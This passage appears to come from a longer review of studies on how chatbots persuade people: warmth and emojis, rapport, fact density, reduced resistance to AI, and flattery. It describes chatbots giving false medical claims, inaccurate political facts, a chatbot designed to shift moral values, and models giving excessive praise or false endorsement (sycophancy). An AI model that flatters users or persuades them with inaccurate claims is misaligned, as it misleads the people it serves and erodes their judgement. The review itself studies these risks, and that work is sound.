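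These explanations are plausible for the warm assistant that made no background references, but the warm assistant that did make them used the same praise and emojis and did better. The researchers propose that people expect a chatbot's manner to be consistent. References to someone's hobbies suit a cheerful assistant but may seem odd from a businesslike one, which could explain why they hurt the neutral assistant. It is less clear why a warm assistant would seem odd without such references, since people are used to cheerful chatbots that know nothing about them.

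Background references may also have diluted the arguments, since they added about 21 words that had no bearing on the budget. But they lengthened warm and neutral answers equally, and hurt only the neutral ones. Warmth didn't lengthen the answers. Both features made the text easier to read, and when the researchers took readability into account, the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant, though its interaction with background references was. Because readability changed along with the assistant's manner, the experiment can't separate their effects.

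The researchers didn't ask participants whether the assistant seemed manipulative, relevant or unnatural, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The plain assistant did best even though participants knew nothing about StormShield and had nothing to gain or lose. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people will rely on a friendly manner under those conditions, so the result counts against the simplest version of the theory that warmth is a peripheral cue.

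### Why most people switched anyway

The assistant's manner made even less difference to decisions. Of the 291 people who had approved the experts' budget, 166 (57%) rejected it after talking to the assistant. The share ranged from 54% to 60% across the four versions, differences that could easily be due to chance. If we pool the groups by tone, 86 of the 151 approvers who talked to a warm assistant switched (57.0%), as did 80 of the 140 who talked to a neutral one (57.1%).

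The margin of error on that comparison is about 11 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of warmth. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the 17-point gain in compliance that Burger and colleagues found when a stranger seemed similar to the participant. However, people who helped the stranger with an essay were doing a favour, and rejecting a budget was not a favour to the assistant.

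The most likely reason so many people switched in every group is that every group got the same arguments. Participants had no earlier opinion about the project to defend. The experts had no chance to reply to the assistant, and even the neutral version ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider. The question also asked whether they would approve the budget "as is", so someone could say no and still think the experts were mostly right. This may be why more than half of the approvers switched even though average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60.

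Some people might also have changed their minds because the researchers asked them twice. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so we can't tell how many. But only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget (9.5%) later approved it, which suggests that most of the changes were a response to the assistant's arguments.

Yazan and colleagues add that a difference of a few points in confidence may be too small to change a yes-or-no decision, and that decisions may depend more on the person than on the assistant's style. People who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant, although they rated it less trustworthy. Warmth changed persuasion in some groups without detectably changing reliance. A company that tested only whether its assistant's tone changed people's opinions could therefore misjudge how that tone affects their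 choices.

### Two kinds of trust

Neither warmth nor background references significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant, though we might expect warmth to work by increasing trust. Yazan and colleagues measured two kinds of trust. They define emotional trust as feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. For competent trust, they asked whether the assistant was unbiased and honest and had integrity.

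Competent trust and emotional trust had opposite associations with persuasion. Each extra point of competent trust, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a drop in confidence in the experts that was 3.48 points larger, while each extra point of emotional trust was associated with a drop 2.94 points smaller. For someone who rated the assistant one point higher on both, the drop would therefore be only about half a point larger. The people who moved furthest from the experts thought the assistant was honest but did not feel as comfortable relying on it.

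The researchers' explanation is that people whose emotional trust exceeds their competent trust see the assistant as warm but incompetent, and people rarely defer to someone they see that way. But despite its name, the competent trust scale measures something closer to perceived honesty. It has no question about whether the assistant is able or knowledgeable, so it gives little support to an explanation based on competence.

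A different explanation is that some people are comfortable relying on others in general, so they would feel at ease with the assistant but also keep trusting the experts. This fits the finding that agreeable people, identified partly by describing themselves as generally trusting, reported more of both kinds of trust in the assistant but were less likely to follow it in rejecting the budget.

The opposite signs may also be partly a statistical effect. The two kinds of trust had a correlation of about 0.77, and when two measures overlap this much, a model that includes both is estimating the effect of the difference between them. For decisions, both associations were positive, but only the one for competent trust was significant. Participants also rated their trust after they had made up their minds, so some may have judged the assistant honest because it had already convinced them.

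### A thin kind of warmth

The assistant in this experiment showed warmth only through greetings, praise and emojis. It didn't express concern, respond to anyone's feelings or disclose anything about itself, and the conversation was too short for much rapport to develop. It was therefore similar to the assistant that called Leila's question really smart, but a poor model of a companion app or of an assistant that has helped someone through a difficult month. Yazan and colleagues recommend that future experiments test empathy and responsiveness instead.

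On average, participants rated the neutral versions of the assistant 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of the scale, and the warm versions 5.41. The experiment thus compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one, a much smaller difference than psychologists create when they compare a kind confederate with a rude one.

The city and the flood were also fictional, but Leila would be spending her own money, so she might care more about whether the assistant was on her side as well as whether its arguments were good.

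### Agreeing with wrong answers

Before the flood experiment, the same researchers ran a quiz that gave a different result. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. Participants could ask the chatbot more, search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

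The researchers had a chatbot rewrite the neutral answers to make them warmer. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the neutral chatbot was again fairly warm.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (an effect of 0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.03). Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a two-in-three chance of accepting it from the warm one. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the answer elsewhere.

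It didn't significantly reduce their accuracy on these questions either. These findings are compatible because each question had four options, and a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth may have led some people to switch from one wrong answer to another.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect appeared when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate when it was right was almost as large, at 0.66, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). So warmth may have made people a little more inclined to agree whether or not the chatbot was right. Even for this, the evidence is fairly weak, because the effect across all the questions was 0.47 and not significant (p = 0.077).

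The researchers think that warmth worked without people noticing, since only seven participants mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. This is weak evidence, because people may notice a chatbot's manner without thinking it worth reporting. Four of the seven viewed the warmth negatively, and one complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite its cheerfulness.

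### Chatty chatbots and false medical claims

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a prompt from a list, read an answer containing false information in either a more or a less conversational style, and rated the answer's credibility. One of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

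People found the conversational version more credible. They may still not have believed it, since a rating can rise from very low to fairly low, and nobody had to choose a treatment. But the result is worrying, because if a chatty manner can add credibility to claims as badly wrong as the one about ginger, it could presumably do at least as much for a subtler error.

Liao and Sundar explain the result with what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. They argue that people are less likely to apply this rule to a chatbot with a conversational style, so they trust it more. An earlier conference abstract on the same experiment gave more weight to *social presence*, the feeling of being with someone. The two explanations are compatible, but the change in emphasis suggests that the reason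 for the effect is less certain than the effect itself.

The experiment also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click if they wanted to, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone made no difference. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and that nearly half of those given the choice did so. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the optional button probably looks more effective than it is.

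A conversational style differs slightly from warmth. Sundar says a chatbot's conversational answers seem tailored because they are so specific to the user's question. Such answers may suggest understanding as well as goodwill, and so raise both perceived competence and perceived warmth, as the kind words of Chaiken's administrator did.

### Personality and donations

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom chat for three minutes with an agent called Alex, which asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Alex was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, for a total of eight personalities. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate.

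The eight personalities didn't differ significantly in how much they raised (p = 0.07). The pessimistic agents raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, but the effect was very small and borderline significant (p = 0.05). Yet people rated the pessimistic agents 0.22 points less trustworthy and 0.37 points less competent.

In the same study, participants who felt more positively about Alex also donated more, which might suggest that good feeling towards an agent increases donations. Each extra point of perceived closeness to Alex, which participants indicated by choosing between pictures of overlapping circles, was associated with a donation €1.00 larger. The difference was €0.97 for each extra point of trust and €0.92 for each extra point of competence.

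If trust and competence caused giving at those rates, the pessimistic agents should have raised about 55 cents less per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92). Instead, they raised slightly more. Either the associations are mostly not causal or something else about the pessimistic agents offset the loss. Participants rated their closeness and trust after donating, and someone who has just given €8 may well feel closer to the agent that asked for it. People who care about wildlife may also give more and feel closer to an agent that campaigns for it.

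Genç and colleagues favour the possibility that people made up for the loss by giving to feel better, since the pessimistic agents left them in a worse mood. But the researchers didn't test this. The pessimistic agents also dwelt on loss and death while the optimistic ones told success stories, so the experiment varied what the agents said as well as how they said it. Optimism is also at best related to warmth.

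*Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (University of Kansas, 2026) reports only associations of this kind, from a survey of 277 people who use assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less of a security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Andrew Chen, who led the work, concludes that people who feel comfortable with an assistant forget about the risk. It could also be that people who don't worry about security find it easier to enjoy a device that listens to them. Even so, the survey raises the concern that a pleasant assistant might make people less careful about what they tell it, a possibility the persuasion experiments don't cover.

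### Do the results conflict?

Some of these results are easy to reconcile. People could find a chatty health assistant more credible without following its advice, just as participants in the flood experiment lost different amounts of confidence in the experts but rejected the budget at the same rate. The donation study provides little evidence about warmth because its agents differed in what they told people. The voice-assistant survey didn't vary anything.

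The flood experiment and the quiz are harder to reconcile. The same researchers ran both, using nearly the same praise and emojis, and both measured whether people accepted what a chatbot told them. Yet warmth on its own made people less persuaded in the flood experiment and more inclined to agree in the quiz. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth helps mainly when people are uncertain, and that uncertainty mattered little in the flood experiment because a wrong decision had no consequences. But the stakes in the quiz were also low, at ten pence a question, and participants in the flood experiment had even less information to base their decision on.

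A better explanation may be that the chatbots had different tasks. In the quiz, the chatbot offered an answer to a factual question, and agreeing with it was an easy way to settle a conflict between sources. In the flood experiment, the assistant tried to undermine experts whom people had already read, and praise is more suspicious from someone arguing a case than from someone simply answering a question. No experiment has tested this by giving the same chatbot both tasks. Chance is also a serious possibility, because each effect of warmth comes from a single experiment and had a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03.

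Another problem is that the flood experiment and the quiz measured warmth but not liking. If emojis irritate as many people as they charm, a warm assistant may be no better liked than a neutral one, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the effect of liking. Influence doesn't require liking either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people talked to a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and to an ordinary one for comparison. It found no significant difference in how much they liked the two chatbots or how convincing they found them.

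For Leila's retailer, the flood experiment and the quiz give little reason to think that another compliment or a few emojis would sell many more dehumidifiers. They provide much less evidence about the friendliness that assistants already have. Both neutral chatbots scored above the midpoint for warmth without being told to be friendly, so any influence from their ordinary manner was present in both groups and the comparison couldn't measure it. To measure that influence, researchers would need to test a chatbot that gives the same facts without the friendliness.

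## Experiments that remove rapport and keep the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came close to testing a chatbot that gives the same facts without the friendliness. They had an AI try to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Removing much of the friendly, validating language made no detectable difference, but removing facts and reasoning cut the effect by about two-thirds. A far larger set of experiments on political persuasion also suggests that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. Rapport could still make a modest contribution that these studies could not detect. Another series of experiments offers an explanation that doesn't involve warmth: people argue less when they think they are talking to an AI.

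### Taking a conversation apart

Persuasive chatbots are often both informative and friendly. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison of GPT-4 with human persuaders. GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences, made more arguments and recommended particular vegan brands and universities. It also agreed with people more often and used more pleasantries, and people found its conversations more pleasant. A comparison like this can't show which of these differences affected persuasion.

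In an *ablation* experiment, researchers remove one feature from a treatment that works and see whether the effect shrinks. If it does, the feature was probably contributing. An effect that doesn't shrink shows that the treatment can work without the feature, although something else may have made up for the loss.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the complete treatment, which combined facts with rapport. In the study, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that evidence does little to change these beliefs because they meet emotional or social needs. The AI may have persuaded people by giving them better evidence than they had seen before, but it was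 also patient and respectful, which may have made them less defensive.

In the first of the two new experiments, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average was 82. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 and rated the sentence again.

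Costello and colleagues told the baseline AI to persuade the user by responding to their reasoning. The second version's instructions didn't mention persuasion and asked only for accurate information about the evidence. They told a third version to persuade in as few words as possible. They told a fourth to persuade without counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, while making clear that it thought the theory was false.

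To see how these instructions changed the AI's approach, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's messages for 16 techniques, such as citing experts and telling stories. They then combined related ratings of the first message in each conversation into broader scores. The rapport score measures how much the AI tried to build a respectful relationship, find common ground, show patience and address the emotional needs behind the belief. The evidence score measures how much it rebutted the theory with conflicting evidence, other explanations and logical objections. The table shows how far each score differed from the baseline, in standard deviations.

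| Version of the AI | Drop in belief (points) | Rapport score | Evidence score | Factual claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 | 0 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Informs only | 11.6 | −1.42 | −0.17 | 33.2 |
| Short replies | 13.8 | −1.12 | −0.35 | 17.7 |
| No facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −0.03 | −1.90 | 7.1 |

The AI that only informed people was just as effective as the baseline, with a far lower rapport score and about the same evidence score. The AI without facts was much less effective than the baseline, with the same rapport score and a far lower evidence score. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the baseline conversation, compared with 5.7% after the one without facts.

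Even the 3.8-point drop may overstate how well the AI did without facts. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The AI also used some reasoning despite the ban, including a fairly good argument to a participant who believed that an ancient group secretly controls society. It asked them to think how hard it is to keep a secret among a few friends, let alone across the world for centuries. The participant's confidence fell from 75 to 50.

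Two other versions used the baseline AI but changed what participants expected. Some read beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and others that they would debate it, with each side trying to persuade the other. Belief fell by 9.1 and 11.9 points respectively, and neither drop differed detectably from the baseline. The effect apparently did not require a friendly, neutral setting either.

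### Warmth in a message and rapport in a conversation

GPT-4o rated all three of the AI's messages, but the researchers based the rapport score only on the first, so the score can't reflect any ease that develops later in the conversation. It is closer to a measure of warmth and attention to the user's feelings. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they liked the AI.

The second experiment tested something closer to rapport. Some of the 903 participants had the usual three-round dialogue, this time with GPT-5.2, while others read a single message responding to the reasons they had given. The dialogue reduced belief by 14.6 points and the single message by 11.8. After adjusting for the small drop in the group that discussed an unrelated topic, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect. The 95% interval runs from 58% to 101%, so the dialogue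 may have been much more effective than the message or no more effective.

A single message gives rapport no time to develop, though it can still be warm. The AI that only informed people was much less warm but still had three rounds to build rapport. Because the researchers never removed both warmth and the time to build rapport at once, each could have partly made up for the absence of the other.

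The AI's friendly language disappeared as a side effect, since the instructions for the informing version and the short version don't mention tone. When told to be brief, the AI mostly kept the evidence and cut the pleasantries. This makes the result more realistic in one way, because it shows what a plain factual chatbot can do. But the informing AI also made about a quarter more factual claims than the baseline, and those extra claims might have compensated for the lost warmth.

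The number of claims seems unlikely to explain much. The short version made a third fewer claims than the baseline and did at least as well. Across both experiments, conversations with a greater number of specific factual claims didn't produce larger changes in belief. Whether a claim answers a person's reason for believing the theory may matter more than how many claims there are.

### How much rapport could still contribute

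The comparisons between versions could reliably detect only large differences. Costello and colleagues calculate that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 to 7 points, more than half the baseline effect. If friendliness contributed 2 or 3 points, the experiment would probably have missed it.

After adjustment for people's initial beliefs, the informing AI did 0.55 points better than the baseline, with a 95% interval from 3.7 points worse to 4.9 points better. The baseline's extra warmth could therefore account for up to about a third of the baseline's effect. The warmth probably had less effect than likeability did in Chaiken's experiment, where the likeable administrator had an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations over the unlikeable one. That would be roughly 6 points here, given how much people's changes in belief varied. But Chaiken's unlikeable administrator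 had insulted his audience, whereas the informing AI was only businesslike, and its users had read that it was "neutral and non-judgmental".

The researchers also found that people did not change their minds more when the AI's first message scored higher on rapport. Each additional standard deviation of rapport went with a drop in belief that was 0.11 points smaller, with an interval from 2.2 points smaller to 1.9 points larger. Each additional standard deviation of evidence went with a drop that was 4.85 points larger. These are only associations, because the AI decided how warmly to write to each person. If it wrote more warmly to people who seemed especially attached to their theory, that could hide a persuasive effect of rapport.

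People's attitude to the source mattered a little. In data from three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI, measured on a seven-point scale before the conversation, was associated with an effect about 2 points larger. But people with fairly low trust still moved by about 11 points. Trusting AI in general is also different from liking a particular chatbot.

The version without facts is a poor test of what rapport can do alone, because it often ignored what people had written. It also told many more stories and made more appeals to empathy than the baseline. It answered one believer in a UFO cover-up by saying that mysteries grow in the retelling, like childhood stories of hidden treasure. That person's confidence fell from 85 to 10, but most people's fell by less. When participants later explained why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them, 24% of those who had talked to this version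 complained that it was superficial or off the subject, compared with 4% for the other versions. A warm chatbot that had no facts but listened to people might have been more persuasive.

Facts seem to matter in elections as well. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots argued for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. They changed voters' preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Costello and colleagues add that barring the chatbots from making factual claims made them much less persuasive in Canada and Poland. Voters' preferences are harder to refute than a claim that NASA faked the moon landing, so the importance of facts is not limited to conspiracy theories.

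### Information in political persuasion

The largest body of evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

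Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. The last of these, the information prompt, shifted opinion most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt.

The prompt closest to a test of rapport used *deep canvassing*, a door-to-door campaigning technique in which the canvasser draws out a person's views and listens to them before making a case. In a 2016 field experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that deep canvassing by humans durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. In the AI experiments, the deep canvassing prompt did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

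Listening may still be useful. Conversations were limited to ten turns, so an AI that spent the first few asking questions had fewer left for its arguments. People may also value an attentive listener less when the listener is a machine. And the technique may suit prejudice, which people often connect with their own experiences, better than a policy on rail fares. Still, if making people feel heard were the main reason chatbots persuade, we would expect a prompt designed to do that to beat one that gave no advice.

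Hackenburg and colleagues explain their results by *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76 and an average gain of 0.30 points per claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, including those that differed in model and training. Fitting arguments to the individual user added little, never more than one point.

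The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only eight prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The prompts also changed other things besides the number of claims. A model told to concentrate on evidence may choose more relevant points, organise them better or sound more competent.

In the conspiracy experiments, shorter conversations with fewer claims worked just as well, which also casts doubt on whether the number of claims is what matters. The topics may explain why the results differ. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few pieces of supposed evidence, so one good answer to each may be enough. A policy such as a higher minimum wage has many possible advantages, and each new one can give people another reason to support it.

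Under the information prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate (62%, compared with 78% under the other prompts). The errors don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Even so, persuading people with facts isn't automatically more respectable than persuading them with charm. People can check the claims, but they will rarely check 25 of them in a nine-minute conversation.

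### Why conversation beats a single message

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o, a difference of 2.94 points, and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, a difference of 3.60. The political messages therefore kept about 71% and 66% of the effect of conversation. Both figures are well within the range of uncertainty for the conspiracy study, in which a single message kept 79% of the effect on conspiracy beliefs.

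Some of conversation's advantage probably comes from extra information. In the conspiracy study, the dialogues contained more than twice as many factual claims as the single messages. But extra claims may not explain all of the advantage, and something about the exchange itself may also have helped. At 0.30 points per claim, a conversation would need ten to twelve more claims than the static message to produce a gap of 3 to 3.6 points, and the average political conversation had only 5.6 in total. This calculation isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model.

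Rapport is one possible reason a conversation might persuade people more than a static message. A more mundane one is that people can raise an objection and get an answer to it. If Leila worries about the cost of running a dehumidifier, a product page that doesn't mention electricity may not persuade her, while an assistant can tell her what it would cost per week. That would be an effect of interaction, not warmth. Conversations also take longer, and people may take more interest in a discussion they are part of. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give one group a conversation and another the same claims and answers in one long message, and vary the warmth of both.

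Newer experiments also suggest that AI persuades through the information it supplies. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament across 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. After further coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. The researchers conclude that the AI normally wins by supplying more information more quickly.

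That is a reasonable interpretation, but the limits on speed and length would also have cut any reassurance, praise or other friendly remarks. The tie does suggest that being human gave the experts no large advantage. If personal connection were decisive, we might expect canvassers with years of door-to-door experience to beat an AI that could write no faster than they could.

One of these experiments measured what people did as well as what they thought. The AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Donating is a form of compliance, and liking seems to affect compliance more than it affects belief. People might give because the AI informed them, because they enjoyed talking to it or because it asked at the right moment. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the explanation based on speed and length using opinions,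 so it may not apply equally to donations.

All of these studies also paid people to take part. Simon argues that the hard part of persuasion outside the laboratory is getting someone's attention. Warmth might matter more there, because people can leave a chatbot they find tedious. In the political experiments, participants needed only two turns to get paid but averaged seven, so the chatbots evidently held their interest. If a friendly manner keeps people talking, it could increase persuasion by exposing them to the facts for longer, even if it doesn't make any single argument more convincing.

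### Arguing back less

People might also accept more from an AI because they resist it less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that he and S. Jung ran on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were discussing the question with either a chatbot or another person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

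Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and they made fewer statements defending their own position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said this was because it has no real opinions or because its position is fixed in its programming. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they see little point in arguing with an AI they think they can't persuade.

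Arguing also strengthens the arguer's existing opinion, because they have to think of reasons for it. Someone defending evening exercise, for example, might think of better sleep or relief from stress. People who don't argue miss this reinforcement and are easier to persuade.

Three further results support the explanation. When Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued with it more and its advantage over the supposed human shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. When participants read a message they couldn't reply to, the AI label gave no advantage.

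This explanation doesn't depend on warmth. The same language model wrote both sets of replies, so the supposed AI wasn't designed to be any friendlier than the supposed human. The conversations may have differed later, since a model responds differently to someone who argues, but that difference would have come from how people responded to the label.

Chatbots can't be persuasive only because people argue with them less. The conspiracy believers who talked to the AI that didn't use facts also knew it was an AI, and most of them barely changed their beliefs. Low resistance may make people more receptive to good arguments, but the AI still has to make those arguments.

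It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond matters of opinion. Costello and colleagues told some conspiracy believers that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other. A similar goal weakened the AI's advantage in Tomaino's experiments, but here belief fell as much as usual. They also cite a 2025 study by Esther Boissin and others in which conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. People may be reluctant to argue with experts too, or they may find a specific fact about the moon landing hard to dispute, whoever presents it.

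If Tomaino is right, making a chatbot more humanlike could reduce its influence by making people want to argue with it. That might help explain why praise and emojis made the flood-barrier assistant less persuasive, though nobody has tested this. Liao and Sundar's health experiment suggests instead that people trust a chatbot more when it seems less like a machine. But their participants read a single answer and couldn't argue with it, so a humanlike manner could have increased trust without provoking resistance. In a longer conversation, it might increase both trust and resistance.

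## Praise and flattery that stop short of false agreement

An assistant can praise people without agreeing with anything they believe. The flood-barrier experiment used praise as one of its cues but paired it with emojis, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of praise. Psychologists have fairly good evidence that praise makes people like whoever gives it, and some evidence that this holds for praise from computers and for compliments that people recognize as insincere. Experiments with language models suggest that a friendly tone affects people's judgements far less than endorsing their actions does, and that praise combined with agreement can seem fake. These experiments don't show that praise alone changes what people believe about the subject under discussion.

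### Four replies to a weak business plan

Suppose Daniel wants to open a board-game café and asks an assistant about his business plan before signing a five-year lease. He has carefully collected quotes from suppliers, but the café would cover its rent only if every table were full every evening. The assistant could reply in at least four ways.

| Kind of reply | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
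| Polite and accurate | Thanks for sending this. The café covers its rent only if it is full every night, so I wouldn't sign the lease on these figures. |
| Accurate, with deserved praise | The same warning, plus: Your supplier quotes are thorough, and you could use them for another site. |
| Accurate, with inflated praise of the person | The same warning, plus: You are a born entrepreneur with a rare instinct for business. |
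| False endorsement | This is a solid plan, and you're ready to sign. |

The polite reply gives Daniel a reason not to sign. If it includes deserved praise, he also learns which part of his work to keep if he looks for cheaper premises, and he may find the warning easier to take. Inflated praise leaves the warning in place but lets him discount it, since he can think that a born entrepreneur might fill every table even if an ordinary owner won't. False endorsement removes the warning, and he will probably sign.

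Calling Daniel a born entrepreneur is flattery, and only the false endorsement is plainly sycophancy. Many researchers use "sycophancy" more broadly. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any praise that exceeds what a person's work and ability warrant. It also cites a survey in which experts disagreed about many behaviours but fairly consistently counted unwarranted praise as sycophantic. Keeping "sycophancy" for false endorsement makes it easier to ask whether praise affects people when the assistant hasn't agreed with them about anything.

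Praise and false agreement also seem to be separate behaviours inside language models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, such as that 18 minus 12 is 5, and sycophantic praise as exaggerated compliments to the user, whether or not the user's claim is true. The researchers found that the two depend on different mechanisms, so a developer might be able to reduce one without changing the other.

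The boundary is less clear when the assistant praises the work. If the assistant had called Daniel's plan brilliant and then warned him about the rent, it would have endorsed the plan and undermined it in the same reply.

Even deserved praise can be flattery. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, argue that flattery is to compliments as lying is to assertions. Flatterers pay compliments to win favour, and would pay false ones if those worked better, so even a true compliment from a flatterer doesn't convey knowledge. Fujiwara and colleagues (2023), in *Sincere praise and flattery*, offer a test that is easier to apply to an AI because it doesn't depend on motives. Sincere praise depends on how well someone has done, and flattery doesn't. By that test, the assistant's compliment on Daniel's supplier quotes is sincere only if it would have praised careless ones less.

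### How freely models give praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran something close to this test. They gave four language models contributions of varying quality from users of varying expertise, such as an engineer doing simple arithmetic or a therapist offering a shallow moral argument. They then calculated how far the praise in each reply exceeded what the situation warranted:

Excess praise = max(0, P − W)

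P is the amount of praise in the reply, and W is the amount warranted. W rises with V − E, where V is the quality of the contribution and E is the quality expected from that person, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A five-year-old who gets a sum right therefore warrants more praise than an engineer who does. If P is less than W, the excess praise is zero.

To set the scale, two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 replies was excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers made the same kind of judgement. They agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less with the researchers, so what counts as too much praise is partly a matter of taste.

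By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. Excessive praise was rare when questions had a right answer. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. When given the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude called the tension between two of its words "genuinely interesting". Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate for Qwen3 30B from 20.4% to 37.7%. Daniel's request for an opinion on his plan also has no right answer, so it is the kind of question that tends to get excessive praise.

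The amount of praise depended only weakly on merit. For GPT-5.4, the tenth of cases that warranted the most praise warranted about 200 times as much as the tenth that warranted the least, but received only about four times as much. A compliment from such a model is therefore only weak evidence of the work's quality. Most of the excess was praise of the work, the kind closest to endorsement. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test how this praise affects users.

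### Why flattery works on the person who receives it

Psychologists have studied praise and flattery between people as part of *ingratiation*, behaviour intended to make someone like you, which also includes doing favours and agreeing with the other person's opinions. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effects depended on the tactic, on how transparent it was, and on whether the person judging was its target or a bystander.

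According to the psychologist Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, bystanders usually notice when an employee is flattering the boss to win favour, because they can see that the employee depends on the boss. The boss is less suspicious, because people like to think well of themselves and the compliment lets them. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, cite Vonk's research as evidence that flatterers also gain credibility. In their own studies, which had 4,612 participants in total, observers tended to see leaders who granted favours to flatterers as naive.

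People usually talk to a chatbot alone, so nobody else is there to notice the flattery. Someone who would laugh if a chatbot called their friend a "born entrepreneur" may be less critical when the compliment is about them.

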